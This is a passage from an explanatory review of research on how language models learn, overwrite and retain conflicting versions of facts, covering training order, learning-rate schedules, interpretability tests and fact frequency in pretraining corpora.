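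This helps explain why repeated epochs did not remove the effect of order in Zhao and Zhu's experiment. If Chen's cosine schedule fell to zero, the learning rate averaged about 2% of its peak during the final block of the second convention. Zhao and Zhu's learning rate never fell below a tenth of its peak, and each year in their final epoch lasted hundreds of steps, so the latest records could still change the model substantially. The two experiments differ in other ways, and neither tested this explanation directly.

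Keeping the learning rate high until the end of training is not necessarily best either. In *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trains models to produce identifiers for web pages, how much a model forgot after seeing an item depended on the sum of the learning rates over the later steps, rather than on the number of steps. The models best retained items that appeared late in training, but while the learning rate was still high enough to learn them. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about introducing new kinds of data late in pretraining, and recommends starting the learning rate decay well after the new data first appears.

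Chen also doubled the proportion of the first convention, which lowered the second's share from 45% to 31%, close to the 33% that frequency matching predicts. When each prompt included a marker for the convention, the order of training made almost no difference. However, these results concern a convention that applies to every problem, and a model may handle separate facts about thousands of people differently.

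### A late minority against an earlier majority

Zhao and Zhu also tested order against frequency. They trained the shuffled model, which had answered 25% of undated questions correctly, for about 2,800 more steps on records it had already seen. For each person, 200 undated records covered every change of value, and 100 dated records in random order covered the whole history. One copy of the model trained on the undated records in chronological order, and another trained on the same records shuffled.

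Accuracy on undated questions was 93% with chronological order and 22% with shuffled order. Frequency cannot explain the difference, because both copies trained on the same statements. For most people, the latest employer probably appeared in a minority of the statements, since the records included all their earlier employers. The learning rate was constant, and Chen's results suggest that this would strengthen the effect of order.

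The chronological copy still answered 98% of dated questions correctly, so it could give the latest value by default without losing the earlier ones. A model trained from scratch could also do this when its records up to 2020 were dated and shuffled and its records from 2021 were chronological and half-dated. No other training arrangement gave high accuracy on both dated and undated questions. In a similar corpus about software tools, which used version numbers instead of years, this arrangement gave 98% accuracy on the latest version, compared with 26% when all the records were shuffled.

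Dated repetition also worked on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model already trained on ordinary text. Zhao and Zhu continued its training on 5,324 real facts from Fabre and colleagues' test set, mixed with web text. Accuracy rose from 42% to 98% on undated questions about current facts and from 40% to 99% on questions about past years. But for facts left out of this training, the model got wrong about a quarter of the past-year questions it had originally answered correctly.

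These experiments suggest that a model will give the later version of a fact if it trains on that version in a long final stretch at a learning rate high enough to change the weights, even if earlier versions are more common overall. Frequency matters more when the versions are mixed together or the learning rate is close to zero by the time the later one appears. Repeating the whole sequence still favors the later version if every pass ends with it at a substantial learning rate. Dates let a model keep several versions, but it learns to use the dates much better when records from different years are mixed. None of these studies measured how long the final stretch must be to outweigh a given majority of earlier versions.

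## Whether the losing version remains in the model

Suppose a model learns that Anya Forger was born in Princeton and then trains on many texts that say Boston. If it now answers "Boston", that answer alone doesn't show whether the model has lost all connection between Anya and Princeton or still stores Princeton but gives it slightly less probability than Boston.

### Four explanations for a changed answer

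The model may have erased the old version, so that its weights link Anya to Princeton no more than to any other city. It may still store Princeton but rank Boston higher. It may give Princeton in reply to some prompts and Boston in reply to others. Or it may blend the two into an answer that appeared in neither set of texts. Each explanation predicts different test results:

| What happened to Princeton | Evidence that would support it |
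|---|---|
| Erased | Under every prompt, Princeton is no more probable than a city that no text linked to Anya |
| Outranked | Princeton is well ahead of such control cities, or becomes the answer when researchers weaken the model's support for Boston |
| Prompt-dependent | Some wordings or tasks reliably produce Princeton, and others Boston |
| Blended | Answers combine parts of both versions more often than in models trained on only one |

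The control city matters because some models accept almost any suggestion. A model that accepts Princeton as Anya's birthplace may also accept Denver. Erasure is the hardest of the four to establish, because another test might still detect a fact that every test so far has missed.

### Two versions competing in the last layers

*Where Knowledge Collides* looks for the losing version in models trained equally often on both versions. The researchers wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The university names are random letters, so the models had no earlier associations with them.

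The researchers continued pretraining four models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on all 3,000 biographies. They also trained a clean copy of each model without the 1,000 extra biographies. The models trained on both versions gave the extra biography's version for about half of the 1,000 people. For those people, the researchers tried to get the models to give the other version.

The researchers first used the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to an earlier layer to estimate what the model would answer if it stopped there. Both copies of GPT-2 XL grew more certain until about layer 40 of 48. After that, the clean copy's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, kept falling toward zero, while the other copy's rose toward 1. If entropy was measured in bits, a value of 1 would mean an even split between two answers. The other three models showed a similar pattern, so the competition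 between versions seems to appear only in the last layers.

The researchers then intervened on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. For each person, they found the 30 heads that contributed most to each version. The table shows how often each intervention switched the answer to the losing version:

| Intervention | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | OPT 2.7B | Qwen3 4B |
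|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy activations from a prompt about someone else with the losing value | 77% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Copy activations from the clean model | 68% | 81% | 98% | 92% |
| Amplify the heads that favor the losing version | 96% | 92% | 99% | 84% |
| Switch off the heads that favor the winning version | 65% | 43% | 48% | 43% |
| The same, sparing heads that favor both versions | 67% | 84% | 99% | 82% |

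If a model produces the losing version after activations are copied into it, that is weak evidence that the model still stores that version. The activations come from a prompt or a model that produces the losing version, so the intervention may have supplied the answer.

Switching off heads adds no information to the model. The corpus had only 25 universities and 32 employers, so a model that had lost the other version and picked a value at random would land on it about 3 or 4% of the time. The much higher rates in the last row are good evidence that the losing version was still in the model, ranked below the winning one. Amplifying heads also uses only the model's own activations, but the researchers chose those heads because they favored the losing version. A stricter test would also amplify the heads that most favor a university no text had linked to the person.

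The heads that determined the answer were not the same for every person. When the researchers intervened only on heads that mattered for at least half of the people, between 5% and 52% of the answers switched. The researchers suggest that a model has a separate route to each version and gives the version whose route the prompt activates more strongly.

The interventions worked less well on facts about real subjects. Amplifying heads switched 48 to 78% of those answers, and fewer heads favored only one version. The models had already trained on an unknown number of texts about these subjects, which may have made the two versions harder to separate.

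The researchers ran each experiment once and did not intervene on the feed-forward layers, where facts are probably stored. The two versions also appeared equally often, so the results don't show whether a version remains in the model when the other is far more frequent or appears much later.

### Facts that disappear and return

Even a very low score on an old fact may be temporary. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They split each attribute's possible values in half, using one half for group A and the other for group B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people, without repeating any of the old biographies.

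When the new people's values came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly. When the values came only from group B's half, recall of group A fell to 12% within about 50 steps, partly recovered, and then declined slowly. The model was training only on new people throughout, so it must have kept group A's facts through the collapse. At the lowest point, it ranked values from group B's half above the correct answers, but among the values in group A's half, it still ranked the correct answer first for 86% of the facts.

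Palit and colleagues explain this with a model of memory much like the one Kaplan and colleagues used. Questions about the same attribute resemble each other, so the keys that represent them have a part in common:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is the same for every fact, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys share. As before, a training step on a new fact affects each old fact by moving its hidden state, the vector from which the memory computes the answer. The effect is proportional to the overlap between the two facts' keys, which is close to α for every pair.

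At first, the errors on the new facts are partly alike because all the correct answers lie in the same half, so the old hidden states all move in the same direction. This raises the scores of answers in group B's half for every old fact, and those answers outscore group A's. But the old hidden states keep nearly the same positions relative to one another, which preserves the information that distinguishes the facts.

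The recovery depends on normalization. Because it keeps every hidden state at a fixed length, a larger shared shift leaves less room for the part specific to each fact. That does little harm while the model still gets the new facts wrong. Once it has learned them individually, the shift obscures what it has learned, so further training reduces the shift. In a simplified version of the model, the shift *s* grows when the following expression is positive and shrinks when it is negative:

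σγ_shared − sγ_individual

σ is the size of the fact-specific part. Each γ measures how much one part of the hidden state favors the correct answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions. γ_shared soon drops to about zero. γ_individual starts negative, which makes the shift grow, and turns positive as the model learns the new facts, which makes the shift shrink. Without normalization, the second term disappears, and in simulations group A never recovered.

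The transformer behaved as this account predicts. For each attribute, the researchers subtracted the average change in answer scores across group A's facts. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

Palit and colleagues consider that slow decline real forgetting. Each old fact also changes slightly in its own way, because of the new facts whose keys happen to overlap most with its key. These changes push different facts in different directions, and training on the new facts does not reverse them, so they accumulate. They dominate when the new answers are spread over the whole range of values, because the errors then have too little in common to produce much of a shared shift.

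The researchers also tested OLMo 2 1B on 422 real facts, of which it recalled 87% before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on new facts of two kinds, then removed the largest single component (the top singular direction) from the change in each weight matrix:

| New facts | Step | Recall of old facts | After removing the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people with random attributes | 80 | 28% | 77% |
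| | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products and their makers | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random component of the same size made no difference. Removing the largest component also lowered recall of the new facts. But in the run on real products, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the point in training when it recalled as many new ones, so the removal did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training.

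With real products, the model never regained its recall of the old facts during training, although the edit shows that it still stored many of them. The researchers' explanation is that a product's name hints at its maker, so the shared shift remains useful and training never removes it.

These experiments added facts about new subjects without contradicting old ones. A text that gives Anya a new birthplace has nearly the same key as the text it contradicts, so it should affect that fact most. According to this account, training does not reverse such changes, so group A's recovery is no reason to expect a contradicted version to return on its own.

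### Different answers to different prompts

After Davidson and colleagues updated invented facts in eight language models, the models gave only the new answer to open questions but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. They had first taught the models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an invented disease. Each fact had ten wordings, and the update replaced the answer in all of them. None of the new sentences said that the old answer was wrong, so nothing in training directly taught the models to reject it.

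Models also learned to recognize correct answers before they could give them. After further training on unrelated facts, their accuracy on open questions collapsed, while their accuracy on checking answers fell more gradually and leveled off higher. A model's failure to give an old answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has erased that answer.

Comparing the old answer with another wrong answer helps show that accepting the old one reflects memory. Davidson and colleagues did this by asking commercial models from OpenAI and Google whether a song had held a certain position in the US singles chart in a given week. The models rejected songs that had held the position a week earlier or later less often than they rejected random songs from the top ten. The difference faded as the gap approached five weeks.

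This suggests that the models had stored neighboring answers, but not necessarily that outdated ones had survived an update. For Gemini 3 Flash, songs from later weeks caused about as much confusion as songs from earlier weeks, which could simply mean that it had stored the dates imprecisely. GPT-5.4's errors leaned toward earlier weeks, as expected if old values persist.

Tian and Rizoiu tested models trained on false capitals by asking for the currency or continent of a country's capital. One prompt asked for only the answer, and the other asked the model to name the capital first. Across 231 questions to three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the models gave the answer that matched the false capital 63 times when they named the capital first, but only once when they did not. Models trained on true statements never gave the answer that matched the false capital.

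This is good evidence that the false capital affects some prompts and not others. It is weaker evidence that the true capital is also still in the model, because a model can link France directly to the euro without using the fact that Paris is the capital. Only four of the questions also passed the researchers' strictest checks, such as confirming that the model could give the false capital's currency. All four followed the same pattern, but they came from a single trained model.

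### What a correction leaves behind

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether training on true statements corrects a model that has learned false ones. They replaced every true statement about the capitals of 11 countries with a false one, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the altered data, and then trained it for 2,048 steps on the true statements. They did this three times with different countries.

After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96 to 100% of direct comparisons. In the eight-card game, a fixed rule turned each model's answers into a pick, which was the true capital only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random picks. For models that had trained only on true statements before the same correction, the figure was 88.4%.

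According to the paper, the correction restored the fact but not the decisions built on it. However, the same models had scored between 81 and 94% in the game before the correction, so their decisions got much worse during it. The control models still did well after the same correction, so something about the earlier training on false information, not further training alone, made the correction harmful.

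Most of these errors did not come from the false capital. The rule picked it in only 25 of 825 games, compared with about 100 expected from random picks. The models' answers had also become almost uninformative, because the models answered "true" to 50% of the questions where that was correct and 49% of those where it was not. The models had lost the ability to use the fact in this task, which does not mean they still held the false version.

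A second experiment, which added false statements but kept the true ones, provides better evidence that the false version survives. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons, the same as the controls. But the true capital's median lead in log probability was only 4.5 to 5.1, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in the controls. When explicitly told to use the false capital, the models chose it in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for the controls. After correction, the false capital seems to have ranked below the true one but remained more accessible than in a model that had never learned it.

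The true version did not return without a correction. In the same experiment, the researchers instead trained the models for 2,048 steps on geography statements that left out the affected countries. Answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. This fits the expectation that a contradicted version does not recover the way group A's facts did.

### Answers that neither source contains

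A blended answer would combine parts of both versions, such as the month from one birth date and the year from another. A model that gives Princeton and Boston equal probability has not blended them, because each answer names one of the two cities. None of these studies clearly shows blending, although Tian and Rizoiu report two results that could look like it.

In the card game, false training increased picks of cards that were neither the true nor the false capital. The smallest model switched from the true capital to one of these other cards 11 percentage points more often than two truthfully trained models normally disagree. But the rule picks the card that best fits seven answers. For France, if some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best overall match may be Rome. The rule can therefore produce these picks even if the model has stored no link between France and Rome.

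The other result comes from models trained on false Facebook posts that gave the number 183 instead of 24 in a claim about the Australian bushfires. Partway through training, these models gave 183 in 22 of 48 answers. By the end, 15 of those 22 answers had changed to 133, which lies between the two numbers. However, models trained on neutral text also often gave 133, so this change is not evidence that the models combined 24 and 183.

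Some answers repeated the false claim about arrests for arson but gave 13 as the number of people. These answers match neither source, but they look more like the result of a model retaining the story without the number than a blend of the two sources. A clearer test of blending would train models on two birth years for each invented person, such as 1940 and 1960, and check whether they answer 1950 more often than models trained on only one of the years.

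### Traces that may not affect answers

Researchers can sometimes detect information in a model's activations that never shows up in its answers. *Fresh in memory* replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases and divided the people into six groups. It then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions and answers about one group after another, with five passes through each. Afterward, a linear probe on the activations could tell whether a person it had not trained on came from the first group or the last, with over 90% accuracy.

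The researchers next trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In a version with more natural aliases and wording, accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%. The mixed training did not reward the model for preserving the original order, but removing the trace of that order would not have improved its predictions, which may be why the trace lasted.

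The trace depends more on the person than on the individual statement. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe could identify the stage in which the model had trained on a particular question only about 60% of the time, and this signal vanished after mixed training. The experiments included no contradictions, but this result suggests that a probe might detect that a model had recently trained on texts about Anya without detecting whether they said Princeton or Boston.

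A trace that a probe can read may also have no effect on the model's output. Researchers train the probe to find the difference, but the model itself may not use it. After some extra fine-tuning, the model could report which of two stages a person came from with about 80% accuracy. This shows that it can use the information, but not that it does so when answering an ordinary question. Researchers could test this by changing the activations along the direction the probe uses and checking whether the model switches from one version to the other.

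Similar caution applies when a probe appears to identify the truth better than the model's answers do. Liu, Casper and colleagues (*Cognitive Dissonance*, 2023) found that the probe's advantage often came from better calibration on uncertain answers, rather than from a larger share of answers that were both correct and confident. Disagreement between a probe and the model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored a correct version that it fails to give.

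## Evidence from public checkpoints and real corpora

Models trained on ordinary text also recall frequent facts much better than rare ones. But nobody knows exactly how often such a model has trained on each version of a fact, so it is harder to show that repetition causes the better recall, and even harder to find out how the model handles contradictory versions.

### Counting a fact in a corpus

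Researchers can't read trillions of tokens to find every statement of a fact, so they usually count co-occurrences, documents or sentences that contain both the subject and the answer. For the fact that Boeing makes the 747, *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) counted the Wikipedia sentences that contain both names. It ignored capitalization and accepted aliases, so "Boeing" and "Boeing Commercial Airplanes" both matched.

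This method misses statements that replace the name with a pronoun, such as "She was born in Oslo", and paraphrases that use an unlisted alias. It also counts denials, so "Oslo is not the capital of Sweden" adds one to the count for Oslo and Sweden.

The usual counts also leave out contradictions. Suppose 700 documents give Oslo as a singer's birthplace and 300 give Turin. A researcher who treats Oslo as the correct answer records 700 exposures, the same number as for a singer with 700 documents that all agree on her birthplace.

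Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, checked how often matched documents are useful. They had GPT-5 label up to 20 documents for each question they used from four test sets. Depending on the test set and search method, GPT-5 labeled 10% to 61% of the documents as containing enough information to answer the question, and 40% to 92% as at least on a related topic. One researcher also labeled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 only moderately.

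*LMEnt* (2025) provides both a corpus with labeled entity mentions and models trained on it. Such labels offer an alternative to matching names as strings, but they show only where a text mentions a person, not which birthplace it gives.

These errors matter less for ranking facts than for measuring exposures. If a third of the matching documents state the fact, whether the fact is common or rare, the ranking is still correct, but a count of 100 documents means only about 33 exposures.

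### Fact frequency and recall in OLMo

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact in each language, they counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer as written in that language.

English accuracy reached about 80% after 50,000 steps, or 209 billion tokens, and hardly rose over the next 350,000 steps. Across all languages, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and its chance of correct recall was weak at 5,000 and 10,000 steps, reached 0.95 by 30,000, and was 0.93 at the last checkpoint. The weak early correlation resembles the plateau in the synthetic biographies, but it could also mean that the model had not yet seen most facts often enough.

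A single answer is either right or wrong, so a chance of recall has to be an average over many facts. Individual facts are harder to predict. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. These are the results for seven of the languages:

| Language | Best threshold (documents) | Facts classified correctly | Correct answers below the threshold |
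|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| French | 19 | 64% | 134 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% | 296 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

These percentages make frequency look more useful than it is. The model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so a rule that always predicted success would be almost as accurate as the frequency threshold. In a language where the model gets most facts wrong, always predicting failure would also be right most of the time.

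In every language except English, the model correctly recalled more than 100 facts below the threshold. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these answers to transfer from English. A fact that is rare in Catalan text may appear in thousands of English documents. In support of this, the model's internal representations of a question and its English translation were more similar for rare facts it got right than for those it got wrong.

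Some of these answers may be guesses, though. They were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, where a name can be a strong clue. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by assigning attributes at random.

### Recall and the number of exposures

Christoph and colleagues trained eight models from scratch on the same 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The models used four architectures, each in a small version of about 200 million parameters and a medium version of about 400 million. GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, while xLSTM and Mamba2 process text without standard attention. For each fact, the test checked whether a model gave the correct statement a higher probability than statements with other answers:

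| Architecture | Under 1,024 matching sentences: small | Medium | 1,024 or more: small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% | 28.6% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% | 29.0% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 26.8% | 30.5% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

The medium model did better on the rarer facts in all four architectures, though by only 2 to 4 percentage points. It did better on the most frequent facts in just two of the four. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models can learn rarer facts.

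The researchers also fitted a curve for the chance of recalling a fact with *x* matching sentences:

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A higher α means a model learns more from the same number of sentences. For the medium Llama model, α was 0.12, and the curve gives 12% recall with no matching sentences, 34% with 10, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. The 12% probably comes from guesses and statements the count missed.

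This curve greatly underestimates recall of frequent facts. The medium Llama model recalled 85.4% of the facts with at least 1,024 matches, but the curve does not reach that level until about 3 million matches. The overall accuracies imply that only about 3% of the facts were this frequent, so they had little influence on the fit.

Christoph and colleagues also tested checkpoints throughout training, counting only the exposures up to each checkpoint. Accuracy at a given number of exposures leveled off fairly early in training, especially for rarer facts. Chang and colleagues similarly found that further pretraining did not increase the gain from an exposure.

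### Estimating causes without retraining

Elazar and colleagues made an early attempt to separate the effect of frequency from the other differences between frequent and rare facts. They studied 32 models of the BERT type, which fill in a missing word, and tested three shortcuts a model might use:

- repeating the answer from an identical sentence in the training data
- giving the answer that appears most often with the wording, whoever the subject is
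- giving the answer that appears most often with the subject, whatever the wording asks

To measure reliance on the subject, the study compared the answer that appeared with it most often against the second most frequent one, using the same prompt and adjusting for the number of co-occurrences. Some prompts asked about a different relation or contained a denial, such as "Paris is not the capital of". A model that still completes this prompt with "France" fails to account for the denial.

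For the standard BERT model, the estimated effect was 18.5 percentage points for the subject, 12.4 for the wording and 3.0 for identical sentences. The effect of the subject was close to zero in models with random weights, as expected. Zhang and colleagues later found that a model trained on invented facts similarly ignored "not".

The effect varied widely by relation. Averaged over 25 BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights and data order, reliance on the subject was about 58 points for manufacturers and capitals but only 1.9 for birthplaces. The Barack Obama and Chicago example therefore uses a relation where this shortcut seems to matter little.

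Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a factor missing from their causal diagram, perhaps a subject's fame, could bias these estimates. They did not measure how large the bias might be.

### Replacing documents and retraining

Nadkarni and colleagues tested the effect of documents directly by changing part of OLMo 2's training data. Their method for suppressing a fact has four steps:

1. Find facts that the model first gets right at a particular checkpoint and keeps getting right at later ones.
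2. Go back to the previous checkpoint and find the documents the model trained on between the two that contain both the subject and the answer.
3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones of the same length, and leave everything else in its original order.
4. Retrain over that stretch and test the facts again.

In a more drastic version, they replaced every document that contained either the subject or the answer. The table shows how much each version changed:

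| Model and training steps | Facts tested | Documents replaced: both names | Documents replaced: either name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 1,500–2,000 | about 120 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1 billion parameters, 2,500–3,000 | about 365 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

Removing documents containing both names lowered accuracy in all four cases, but accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. Removing documents containing either name prevented learning entirely. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the replacements had not damaged the model's general recall.

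The smaller intervention probably had only a partial effect because the model had already learned something about these facts. If gains from separate exposures add up, as Chang and colleagues found, a fact that the model first gets right at step 2,000 may depend mostly on earlier documents. The search also missed statements that used other names for the entities. And a model may connect two entities through several documents, none of which mentions both.

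The drastic version also removed indirect evidence and statements that had been missed, but it replaced 28% to 53% of the tokens. Its results show that the model needed documents mentioning the entities to learn these facts at that point, but not what in those documents was responsible. In a smaller test, replacing the matched documents with ones that stated the same relation for other entities had about the same effect as replacing them with unrelated documents. This suggests that the model needed text about the particular pair, not just other examples of the relation.

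The researchers also took documents containing both names from the next stretch of training and trained the model on them earlier. The model then got more of the facts right sooner than it otherwise would have, though not all of them.

Science and general-knowledge questions often have no clear subject and answer to search for, so the researchers used two retrieval methods. One scores documents by shared keywords, and the other compares numerical representations of meaning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, replacing the top keyword matches cut the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3%, and replacing the closest matches in meaning cut it to 59.4%.

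Keyword matching had the larger effect in every test, and GPT-5 judged its matches relevant more often. This suggests that interventions work better when they target relevant documents. However, the keyword matches were also longer. In the SciQ test, they made up 18.9% of the tokens, compared with 10.3% for the other method, so some of the difference may come from replacing more text.

These experiments are the strongest evidence here that exposure to real documents causes a model to learn real facts. They cover only short stretches early in training, and the researchers tested the models as soon as each stretch ended. A model that missed a fact at step 2,000 could still have learned it from later documents.

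### Frequent names as a shortcut

How often a name appears in the training text can affect a model's answer even if the model has learned nothing about the fact in question. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but France appears more often in the training text.

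The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with sentences that correctly compared the areas of two countries. At each checkpoint, they used a simple statistical model to predict which country the language model would choose, based on each country's true area, its position in the question and how often it had appeared in training so far. They then removed one factor at a time to see how much worse the predictions became.

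| Comparison sentences in the training data | What best predicted the model's choices over time |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Frequency, then position for the rest of training |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then true area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then true area within the first 1,000 steps |

The models learned the correct comparison only above some share between 0.01% and 0.1%, much like the threshold for biographies mixed into web text.

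Chan and colleagues tested whether uneven frequencies caused the first phase by resampling the ordinary text so that each country appeared about equally often. This phase became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they also balanced the comparison sentences. The models then learned the correct comparison sooner.

Zucchet and colleagues found that a moderately uneven distribution can speed up learning. The results may differ because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often, so choosing the more frequent name is a useful shortcut in this task. In the synthetic biographies, a person's frequency gave no clue to their birthplace.

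The preference for frequent names weakened during training but never disappeared. Late in training, the models were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent country. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, although some tasks and model sizes did not show all three. A correlation between how often a fact appears and how well a model recalls it may therefore partly reflect a preference for common names, especially in tests that rank a fixed list of answers.

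### Real facts with several versions

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that models store competing versions of real facts. They could not count the versions in the training data, so they used edit histories instead. They classed a fact as changing if its entry in Wikidata, a public database, had more than one edit, and as static if it had none. For disputed facts, they searched controversial Wikipedia articles for words that one user had changed and another had changed back. They removed likely vandalism and synonyms, then checked the results by hand. This gave 2,500 static, 2,495 changing and 694 disputed questions.

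The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Their first measure, semantic entropy, is the average of −log *p* over the groups, where *p* is the probability of a group. A model that divides its probability among conflicting versions of a fact should score higher than one that concentrates it on a single answer.

Their second measure, the persuasion score, compares answers given with and without a passage in the prompt. It averages the divergence between the probabilities that produced each group of answers without the passage and those that produced each group with it. They also counted how often adding the passage changed the answer to the one in the passage.

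Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated the tests on the original three models and added three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The table shows how often the passage changed the answer in their runs:

| Model | Static facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 72.5% | 57.7% | 51.3% |
| Mistral, 7B | 68.5% | 51.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 59.1% | 44.0% | 48.0% |
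| Gemma 3, 1B | 70.9% | 55.6% | 54.6% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 72.1% | 54.2% | 59.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 74.5% | 59.5% | 60.2% |

In all six models, passages changed answers about static facts more often than answers about changing or disputed ones, as Marjanović and colleagues had found. For disputed facts, the figures for the original three models were about 12 to 13 percentage points lower than they had reported.

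Semantic entropy was not consistently higher for changing facts in either study, which seems to count against frequency matching, but the models didn't know most of the answers. After Dey and colleagues fixed an error in the scoring code, the original three models scored only 17 to 23% on static questions without a passage, and 12 to 18% on changing ones. Their varied answers may therefore reflect ignorance more than competition between stored versions of a fact. The models had also been trained for chat, which can change the probabilities a model learned in pretraining.

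Edit counts are also a poor guide to whether a fact has changed. Of the 2,495 facts classed as changing, 1,369 had an edit count of only two, which could reflect a correction or a synonym. Some questions in this group were about who directed a film, which rarely changes.

Tests on an earlier benchmark, MuLan, had led to the opposite conclusion, that changing facts are easier to update. MuLan's changing facts come from types of relation whose correct answer depends on the date. When Dey and colleagues applied the DYNAMICQA measures to MuLan's facts, passages changed Llama 2's answers to 79.5% of questions about changing facts and 70.4% of those about static ones. The same model and measure had given the opposite result on DYNAMICQA's facts, so the choice of facts seems to explain much of the disagreement.

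The difference in how easily changing and unchanging facts could be updated showed no consistent trend with model size. On MuLan's own measure, changing facts were easier to update in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model (47.4% versus 37.7%), but the two kinds differed by less than one percentage point in the 1-billion and 12-billion models.

Both benchmarks test whether a model follows a passage in its prompt. Kim and colleagues' experiments with synthetic corpora showed that this can be a poor measure of how firmly the model has stored a fact. The models trained on dated web snapshots give better evidence about real facts that change, because researchers controlled the order of the training text.

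Neither benchmark shows whether models tend to give the more common version of a real fact, because neither study counted how many training documents gave each version. Researchers could count them for OLMo, whose corpus is public. They would have to separate documents that assert a version from those that deny it or describe it as out of date, which co-occurrence counts cannot do.
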